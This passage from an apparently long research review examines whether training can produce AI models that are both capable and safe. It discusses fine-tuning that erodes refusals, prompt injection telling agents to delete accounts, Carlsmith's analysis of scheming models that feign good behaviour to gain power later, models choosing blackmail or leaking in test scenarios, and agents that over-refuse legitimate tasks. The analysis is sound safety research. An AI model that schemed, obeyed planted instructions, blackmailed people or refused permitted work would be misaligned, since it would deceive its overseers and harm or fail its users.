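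Their experiments give mixed support. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a third model grade the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42. But Llama-3.2-3B's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10, when the team trained it on the same problems with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also scored 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries. These two runs are exceptions to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, although the team did not report how well the models had learned the tasks. The team also did not measure the curvature coupling γ, which would have taken too much computation. The experiments therefore support the first condition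 but do not test the quartic law.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different mechanism in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that safety training flattens the safety loss, reducing its sharpest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then sharpened it again in the last layers, and in the worst case the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to 85.7%. Yet a few safety examples restored the refusals, and a fixed refusal-style prefix halved the rate of unsafe answers without retraining. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept most of what they needed to refuse, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had moved them only a short way from safe behaviour.

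### When the input lacks the necessary information

Some failures persist whatever the model's weights, because the model never receives the facts it needs. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is normal for AI agents, which delete records, move money and send messages for their users. A model can learn to recognise a defamatory paragraph because the harm lies in the text itself. But the harm in a command to delete user 7731 depends on whether the agent's user authorised it, and whether the command came from that user at all or from an attacker who planted it in a document the agent was reading.

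Li and Zhao argue that the input lacks the user's intent and the authority granted, and that training can only teach a model to respond to its input. They conclude that no objective defined on inputs and outputs can teach safe action, and that such objectives can only teach a model to respond to superficial cues that happen to accompany danger. They support this with three earlier studies of their own and give no formal proof, but the core of the argument is easy to prove.

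Suppose an agent receives the text "Delete account 7731" in two situations. In one, an administrator has authorised the deletion and the agent should carry it out. In the other, nobody has authorised it and the agent should refuse. The text is identical in both, and each situation is equally likely. If the agent deletes the account with probability q, it must do so with the same probability in both situations, so its chance of acting correctly is

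½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

No choice of q changes this, and neither does a larger model or more training data.

Missing information can also create a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. If the agent can't tell authorised requests from unauthorised ones, it helps with a fraction q of the authorised requests and safely refuses a fraction 1 − q of the unauthorised ones, so any increase in safety reduces helpfulness by the same amount. If a wrongful deletion is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the best policy is to refuse every time. A developer who saw only the scores might blame the optimizer or the training data for this trade-off, though neither causes it.

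Added context removes the trade-off. If the input includes a field that correctly states whether the deletion is authorised, an agent that follows the field is right every time. If the field is correct for 95% of authorised deletions and 95% of unauthorised ones, the agent is right in 95% of cases. The field has to come from a source that an attacker cannot write to, or the attacker could make the two inputs identical again. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the related point that even a perfectly aligned model cannot verify where text came from if its input does not contain that information.

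A network that receives only the bare command cannot express behaviour that is both helpful and safe. No setting of its weights produces such behaviour, so the training method makes no difference. Adding a reliable authorisation field to the input makes it possible, and the network only has to copy one bit to achieve it.

It is less clear how often real agents face this problem. In one of the studies that Li and Zhao cite, a model trained to resist planted instructions deleted an account when asked to demonstrate the deletion feature "as part of QA testing", and it carried out such attacks 78% of the time. The original model refused that request. The trained models also failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. All the models had the same information, so missing information cannot explain this difference. The original model was probably using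 clues in the text that the defence training had taught the others to ignore.

Another of the studies found that agents without defence training prefer tools with broad access, partly because these need fewer details than a tool limited to one folder. In fewer than 15% of requests, agents used only the authority the task required. But if a user names the folder, the input already shows how much access the task needs. Some of these failures therefore look like failures of selection, which better training could correct. Li and Zhao say it is an open problem how much authority an agent can infer and how much someone must declare. They propose that a separate program hold the user's permissions and check every action against them. This makes sense when the permissions are recorded somewhere the model cannot see.

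### What a proof of unreachability would need

To prove that training cannot reach a combination of capability and safe behaviour, a theorem would have to specify the network's inputs and show that the network can express that combination. Otherwise the obstacle might be missing information or too small a network. The theorem would also have to show that training can produce capability and safe behaviour separately, which the parity theorems do not.

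The theorem would then have to cover every setup in the family, including those that reward capability and safety together and those that teach safety before or alongside the capability. It would also have to use a standard of safety that training can otherwise meet, such as refusing 99% of dangerous requests, because a proof that training never achieves perfection would apply to almost any skill.

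The hardest part is covering every setup. The parity theorems cover large families of setups because the averaged gradient is almost uninformative. A comparable theorem about safety would have to show that acquiring the capability makes the training signal for safe behaviour just as weak. For many capabilities, the opposite seems more likely. A model that knows enough chemistry to be dangerous has probably also learned which compounds are toxic, and a rule for refusing dangerous requests can use that knowledge.

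## Which solution training picks when several fit the data

An early result on image classifiers, where ordinary training misses a bad solution that it could reach, is the clearest evidence that training does not always select a reachable solution.

### A bad solution that training can reach

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first made several copies of every training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and labeled each copy at random, so the network could succeed only by memorizing. They then continued training the network on the original images with the correct labels. They called the memorizing network's weights an adversarial initialization, although producing them takes no knowledge of the correct labels.

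The network ended up labelling 100% of the training images correctly, whether it started from random or adversarial weights. On new images, it labelled 84.8% correctly after a random start but only 56.0% after an adversarial one. These are averages over five runs, which differed little.

The 56% network is the solution that training did not select. The whole procedure that produced it started from ordinary random weights and used only gradient descent, but training on the correct labels alone never produced a similar network. The 56% network and the one trained only on correct labels both fit the training labels perfectly, so the labels cannot explain why training ended at one rather than the other.

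The gap shrank or disappeared when the team changed how it trained on the correct labels:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and regularization | 94.7% | 94.2% |

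Weight regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. Liu and his co-authors concluded that both not only break ties between solutions that fit the data but also change the course of training long before the network reaches one, which makes good solutions easier to find. The momentum result suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps, adds no penalty or data but closed the gap almost completely, so changing the optimizer can also change which solution training selects.

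The team also measured how far the weights moved, as a multiple of the size of the final weights. Plain training moved them 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the adversarial start, which suggests that gradient descent changed the memorizing network only enough to fit the correct labels. With momentum, regularization and augmentation together, the weights moved 12.4 from the adversarial start, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an escape from the bad region. That figure probably exaggerates the distance, because regularization shrinks the final weights and the measure divides by their size. Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its value would count as a distance of 9, but it would barely change the classes that a network like ResNet18 predicts, because the network rescales its signals after most layers.

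Closeness to the starting point doesn't explain why random starts lead to the good solution, because the bad solution was closer to the random initial weights (0.88 away, compared with 0.95 for the good one).

The same pattern appeared with four networks on four image collections, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 percentage points. No developer would pretrain on random labels by accident, and test accuracy measures capability rather than safety. But language models also go through several stages of training, and the earlier stages could affect which solution a later one selects.

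### Equal scores, different behaviour

A developer would notice the 56% network immediately from its test score. Networks that get the same score on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere are harder to tell apart. To look for such differences, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

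All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The team then gave them a test designed to catch shortcuts, in which some items swap subject and object: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these items the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, when guessing would have given 50%. The low-scoring models tended to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words, a shortcut that evidently barely lowers scores on the usual test.

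McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences decide where a run ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that models using the shortcut and models using grammar lay in separate basins, or valleys of the loss. However, most runs did much worse than guessing, so this setup favoured the shortcut. None of the 100 models mastered the swaps, so another seed would probably not have helped much.

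Better data can change how likely training is to pick a given solution. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives a question beginning with "Doesn't". Both rules fit every training question, and every network scored 100% on test questions of the same kind.

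The networks also had to copy statements, and these statements largely determined how the networks generalized when forming questions, even though the copying task contains no information about how to form one. All 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle like the unicorn sentence's, but most seeds learned it when all of the statements had one.

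The number of different sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, the networks memorized the structures they had seen and did not apply a general rule to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the correct rule. In between, accuracy on the distinguishing questions often rose and fell during training, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect.

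Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds for each data mixture. Even when all the copied statements favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the simple one. When 90% of the statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored about 70% and seldom followed either rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but a few followed the simple one and scored 0%.

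The most comparable evidence on safety behaviour comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took billion-parameter models, each pretrained on one of 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. They then gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds, which made 150 models. They recorded how often each one failed to refuse about 3,200 harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards.

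The particular pretraining run had more influence than the dataset on which requests got through. Models that shared a run failed on almost the same requests, and their failure rates across the requests had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. The dataset had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models, although this estimate is rough, with an interval from 12% to 70%.

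Fixing the seed did not make the results repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with its original seed, and after safety training the three versions had an average correlation of only 0.844. Tiny numerical differences, like those that arise when processors work in parallel, seem to be enough to change the outcome of a long training run. Tests of a single model are therefore only partial evidence about the data and methods that produced it. The models were small, and the automatic judge often missed refusals, but the versions also differed in a smaller set of answers that the team labelled by hand.

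Some safety problems depend less on chance than this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, though the amount varied with the seed. One small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some evidence also suggests that training becomes more consistent in larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions across seeds grew more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. This is encouraging,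 but models that agree on ordinary text can still disagree on unusual inputs, as the 100 BERT models showed.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

These experiments show that training selects among solutions, but they don't explain how. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a precise answer for an idealized Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to alignment. After n examples, the region of weight space around a given solution has a cost of approximately

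nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low for a solution in a broad, flat basin, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. The probability of a region is proportional to e^(−cost), so a solution whose cost is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable.

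Suppose that a simple solution has λ = 10 and an accurate one has λ = 50, and that the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001. The learner prefers the simple solution as long as its extra loss costs less than the other's extra complexity:

0.001 n < (50 − 10) log n, or n / log n < 40,000

The simple solution is more probable until about 530,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, its penalty for extra loss is 100, while the accurate solution's penalty for extra complexity is about 460, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable. At a million examples, the penalties are 1,000 and about 553, which makes the accurate solution overwhelmingly more probable.

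Data can change which solution training favors by changing the difference in loss. Suppose the solutions differ on one example in 1,000, and the simple one has an extra loss of 1 there, so the average difference is 0.001. If a developer makes such examples ten times as common, training starts to favor the other solution at about 43,000 examples instead of 530,000. In both cases, training needs roughly 400 to 500 examples that distinguish the solutions. If the data contain none, the losses are equal, and more data only strengthens the preference for the simple solution. In the unicorn experiment, too, no training question distinguished the two rules, but the copied statements could still affect which rule was easier to learn.

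Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that good behaviour is complicated, with many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that looks good on most of the training data is simple. Training might then select the shortcut even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. The formula supports this conclusion only if the shortcut is simpler and its extra loss is small enough. Developers can increase that extra loss by adding training examples on which the shortcut fails.

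It is uncertain how far this applies to gradient descent, which follows one path through weight space and does not keep track of probabilities for every region. Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors cite an experiment that gives some evidence that it does apply. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that generalized, with a low estimated λ, and later moved to a memorizing one with a higher λ, much as a Bayesian learner would as the number of examples grew.

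The image experiment suggests that plain gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner's conclusions depend only on its initial probabilities and the data, but under plain gradient descent the starting weights made a difference of 29 percentage points. With augmentation and regularization the difference was only half a point, so the formula may be a better guide to training that includes them. Even then, nobody has a general rule for converting training steps into a Bayesian learner's n. The 530,000 examples in the calculation are therefore an illustration, not a prediction about any real network.

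### Predicting what training will select

Predictions of this kind matter most for behaviour that tests are unlikely to catch. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He considers arguments that compare the possible finished models and arguments that follow the path training takes.

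A schemer and a model with the intended goal might both earn high reward, so comparing finished models requires considering what else gradient descent favours. Carlsmith calls these other factors "extra criteria", and they amount to inductive biases. Simplicity might favour the schemer, since a goal such as having as many gold coins as possible needs no limits on when or where. Speed would count against the schemer, because it has to use computation to work out when to behave well. Simplicity and speed might instead matter only through their effect on reward. For example, a simpler goal might take up fewer weights and leave more for skills that earn reward.

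The best-known argument here is the counting argument. A huge variety of long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, but a model that performs well without scheming needs a goal close to what the training rewards. If training were a random draw from all high-reward models, it would almost certainly produce a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that training resembles a random draw. He points out that knowing a neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little help in guessing where Bob ate, unless one also knows which food Bob prefers. Yao's count of safe policies had the same weakness. Carlsmith still gives weight to a looser version of the argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and no strong reason yet to rule them out, but he calls it unprincipled and informal.

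Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* considers the order in which a model acquires its goals and knowledge. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode, and it learns to collect any round gold objects. It later learns enough about its own training to be able to scheme. Gradient descent could then raise its reward either by correcting the goal to gold coins or by extending the existing goal beyond the episode. In the second case, the model would want round gold objects indefinitely and collect coins for now to avoid being changed. On this view, training makes whichever change is easier from the model's current state.

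So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them may well be close to the current model. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal should be close too. Partial progress towards scheming may also go unrewarded, as with parity. If partly removing the time limit on a model's goal, or building half of the reasoning that scheming requires, does not raise reward, the gradient will not lead to a schemer. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but not a decisive one, because a network with very many weights may offer gradual routes that nobody has thought of.

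Path arguments matter only if the path affects where training ends. If gradient descent favours one kind of model strongly enough and can always find a way to it, long training will end there whatever came before. Both situations occurred in the image experiment, where the starting weights decided the outcome under plain training but hardly mattered with augmentation and regularization. How much the path matters therefore depends on the training setup, and developers can test this by running the same final stage from several starting points.

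Both kinds of argument may also identify a pressure towards scheming, but neither establishes how strong it is compared with the pressures against it. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, training can overcome those odds as long as a non-schemer is worth 100 extra steps, and a large run may have more than a million. For a Bayesian learner, odds of 2^100 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 69 in total log loss. Over a million examples, an average difference of 0.00007 per example would cancel those odds.

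However, if the schemer and the other model earn exactly the same reward, no difference in loss accumulates, so inductive biases and the path training takes determine the outcome. Carlsmith made up the ratio of 2^100 for the example, so it isn't evidence of how strong those biases are.

The grammar experiments come closer to measuring selection strength. A few test questions are enough to tell which rule a model learned, so the researchers could count how many seeds led to each rule and see how the count changed with the data. Counting schemers would require a test that a schemer could not recognize, because it would behave well on any test it recognized.

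## Correlations between safety and capability across models and training runs

Few researchers can afford to train dozens of large language models and count how often each behaviour appears, so many compare models that companies have already released to see whether the more capable ones are also safer.

### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

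The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, among other subjects. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the benchmarks that separates the models most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and v is the list of weights, then

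capability score of model i = (Bv)_i

Models that do well on one of the twelve benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a single number can summarize all twelve. Among the chat models, that number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores.

The team then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the models fall in the same order on both measures, −1 means the orders are opposite, and 0 means neither order predicts the other. The team reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

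| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automatically written jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
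| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability.

Some of these correlations follow from the way a benchmark calculates its score. The Brier score, which people often use to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. It adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more questions right, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time has no calibration error either, but it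 looks far better calibrated because it scores about 0.05. A measure based on the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

The result for hazardous knowledge follows just as directly from capability, because a model that knows more biology can answer more questions about dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is harder to explain this way, because a capable model doesn't have to flatter its users.

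### Later comparisons

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models show some of the same pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held when the team analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. However, the way a benchmark collected and graded answers predicted its correlations better than its subject did, so some apparent links between safety and capability may come from a shared test format.

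The link between safety and capability is often weaker in tests of what models do than in tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

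The direction of the link can also depend on the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge exams, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. More capable models did better on a set of retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe choices). When the team expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that the change could be due to chance.

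A small sample of models can show a trade-off by chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless actions as harmless and declining to carry out harmful tasks when they tested seven models, but +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

One of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models by that measure and had the second-lowest GPQA score, so it may have scored as safe partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

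### Why released models cannot separate the explanations

If every highly capable model in a comparison is unsafe, both explanations predict the same scores.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because released models are not independent attempts. Eighty failed runs can put an upper limit on a recipe's success rate only if the runs are independent. Developers pretrain on overlapping web text and borrow one another's methods, and a single company may release half a dozen models built in much the same way. If all developers share a practice that makes capable models less safe, testing forty of their models amounts to repeating one experiment.

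Differences in training recipes can also make safety and capability correlate even if capability has no effect on safety. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's release date was a better predictor than its size of whether it would abandon a harmful course of action. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku did so just over 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for the larger but older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The paper attributes this to Haiku's more recent safety training. If newer models are usually both more capable and better trained for safety, capability will appear to improve safety. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models with similar exam scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them.

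*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where the model scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.47. The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, to test whether models were unusually safe in the languages where they were unusually knowledgeable. The correlation fell to −0.03. Nearly all of the original link had come from overall differences between models and between languages, and training data or safety effort could explain those differences as easily as capability could.

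A single capable and safe model can be stronger evidence than the whole correlation, because it shows that safety is reachable at its level of capability. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest GPQA score of Wang and colleagues' 18 models, yet it chose blackmail or leaking in only 1% of decisions, while Mistral-Large did so in 85%. Despite the correlation of −0.44, then, a model with o3-mini's capability could behave well in those scenarios. It is less certain that o3-mini would behave the same way in a real office. It is also weak by current standards, so the example doesn't show whether safety is reachable at higher levels of capability.

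Researchers who train the models themselves can keep most of the training process the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models that had lost more capability tended to show more sycophancy, deception, discrimination and invented facts, but the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.27. The training material mattered much more than the loss of capability. In pairs of models that had lost similar amounts of capability, misbehaviour rose by 0.261 on average in the models trained on material meant to cause it and fell by 0.023 in those trained on control material.

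### Training agents for safety, helpfulness or both

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is the most detailed study of a trade-off across training runs. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model works through several steps with simulated tools. A second model generates the result of each tool call, and a third grades the finished attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but leave room for a harmful mistake. For example, one asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without saying how much larger.

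To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 versions of existing language models on every task, which gave 3,888 attempts. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini scored them all. He then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, making separate sets of pairs for safety, helpfulness and the average of the two.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward. For a preferred attempt y⁺ and a rejected attempt y⁻, the loss is

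−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), with r(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an attempt, π₀(y) is the probability before that stage of training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred attempt gains probability relative to the rejected one. A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started.

Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. He trained each on pairs chosen for safety, for helpfulness, for the average of the two, or for one and then the other, in both orders. He used two values of β and three random seeds, each with a different split of the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. He used one grader's scores to train a model and the other grader to test it, which made it harder for the model to succeed by learning a grader's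 quirks.

All four models were unsafe to begin with. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user which dose to enter.

Averaging Plaut's scores for β = 0.05 over the four models and both graders gives the following results:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
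| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Training on helpfulness and safety together did not avoid the trade-off. The result fell almost exactly on a straight line between the helpfulness-only and safety-only results, which passes through a safety score of 2.16 at a helpfulness of 1.67. Across all the trained models, a single downward line accounted for 77% of the variation in the score changes (R² = 0.77). Part of that fit comes from the gap between two groups, since the scores of models trained only on helpfulness hardly changed, while all the others became safer and less helpful. The fitted line also describes the average outcome of these runs, not the best safety score that any of a set of methods can reach at each level of helpfulness, which a trade-off curve would show.

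Safety training largely survived later helpfulness training. Plaut measured this as the share of the safety gain that remained, with the helpfulness-only model as the baseline. For Phi 4 at β = 0.05, safety was 1.55 after helpfulness training, 2.66 after safety training and 2.39 after safety and then helpfulness training, so the share was

(2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55) ≈ 0.76

The average over the four models was 84% for both values of β. This differs from the experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data quickly weakened a chat model's refusals.

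The result may only reflect weak helpfulness training. On its own, that training left average helpfulness unchanged at about 2.2 and made Llama less helpful. Safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points, and the helpfulness training that followed recovered only 0.14. The two training orders also led to similar final scores, which suggests that safety training had the stronger effect whether it came first or second. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training was ineffective in general but says he has not ruled it out.

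### Why one attempt can score full marks on both

Nothing in the scoring forces an agent to choose between safety and helpfulness. Plaut lists the scores that different kinds of behaviour typically receive:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing altogether | 3 | 0 |
| Completing the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Trying to complete the task unsafely and failing | 0–1 | 0–2 |
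| Noticing missing details and offering the user clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Completing the task directly with only minor risks | 2 | 3 |
| Gathering information to find a safe approach, then acting | 3 | 3 |

In the dosage task, an agent could read the patient's records, contact the doctor for the intended dose and then enter it. The extra steps make the action safe and more likely to be what the user wanted. An agent that only asks the user loses a point for helpfulness because the task is unfinished.

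Across the attempts that supplied the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). This contrasts less with the 0.77 than it appears to, because the 0.01 describes single attempts, which vary a great deal, while the 0.77 describes averages over many tasks, where most of that variation cancels out. The mixture of attempts could also hide a trade-off, since refusals and reckless successes lower the correlation but attempts that fail on both counts raise it. Plaut warns that a low correlation does not mean the two scores are independent.

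Models that scored high on both helpfulness and safety are better evidence that the two can go together. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training data, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety, far above the line. Some training setup can therefore produce that combination, although OpenAI's setup and model size may differ greatly from Plaut's.

### What could explain the line

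Plaut leaves open whether the line comes from a limit of DPO, a shortage of data, a real conflict between safety and helpfulness, or something else.

DPO's loss could produce such a line because it depends only on the difference between r(y⁺) and r(y⁻). If training lowers r(y⁺) by 1 and r(y⁻) by 5, the difference rises by 4 and the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to produce the careful attempt. A model could learn to avoid reckless actions this way without learning what to do instead, and then fall back on asking or giving up. If this is the cause, more pairs would not help DPO much, but a different method trained on the same attempts should produce models off the line, for example by imitating only the attempts with full marks on both scales. Plaut notes that methods designed for several objectives might do better than the plain version of DPO he used.

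If a shortage of data were the cause, the opposite should happen, and DPO itself should leave the line once it has enough examples of safe and helpful behaviour. Such examples were scarce, with 2,093 or 3,580 pairs in the joint sets, depending on the grader, compared with 10,151 to 13,380 in the sets for a single score. Each run used only the pairs from its 72 training tasks. Plaut trained on the joint pairs three times instead of once, but the extra passes added no new situations.

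The rule for choosing joint pairs may have mattered more than their number. It required an average gap of 2, so the preferred attempt's two scores had to total at least 4 more than the rejected attempt's. Since the highest possible total is 6, a rejected attempt could total at most 2. A complete refusal (3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness) and a reckless success (0 and 3) both total 3, so neither could be the rejected attempt. Joint training therefore never showed a model that careful work is better than refusing or succeeding recklessly. It could also reward recklessness, since an unsafe success that scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness would beat an attempt that scored 0 on both. Adding more pairs chosen by the same rule would not fix this, but lowering the required gap to 1.5 would let a perfect attempt beat both a refusal and a reckless success.

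This weakens the study's most striking result. The joint training examples left out the comparisons that define the target combination, so joint training was a less direct attempt to produce that combination than it appears. Its failure is what we would expect if the selection explanation were correct, and it is poor evidence that these models could not have learned to be both safe and helpful.

If capability and safety conflicted, models would stay on the trade-off line whatever the training method or data. GPT-5.1 rules out a conflict that applies to every network, but one could still apply to small models. Working out what information is missing and where to find it takes skill, and a model without that skill may be able to avoid harm only by doing less. In that case, larger models should do better than smaller ones after the same training.

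Phi 4, the largest of the four, offers a little support for this. When it was trained on Qwen's scores and tested by GPT-5 mini, training on helpfulness and then safety at β = 0.1 raised its safety from 1.30 to 2.02 and its helpfulness from 2.20 to 2.30. When the graders swapped roles, the same sequence raised its safety from 1.78 to 2.66 but lowered its helpfulness from 2.67 to 1.81. The tradeoff varied in this way for the other models too. On average, safety training at β = 0.05 lowered helpfulness by about 0.4 points for each point of safety gained in the first arrangement and by about 1.0 in the second. We would not expect such a difference if the tasks themselves created a fixed conflict between safety and helpfulness, though the graders' standards could account for some of it.

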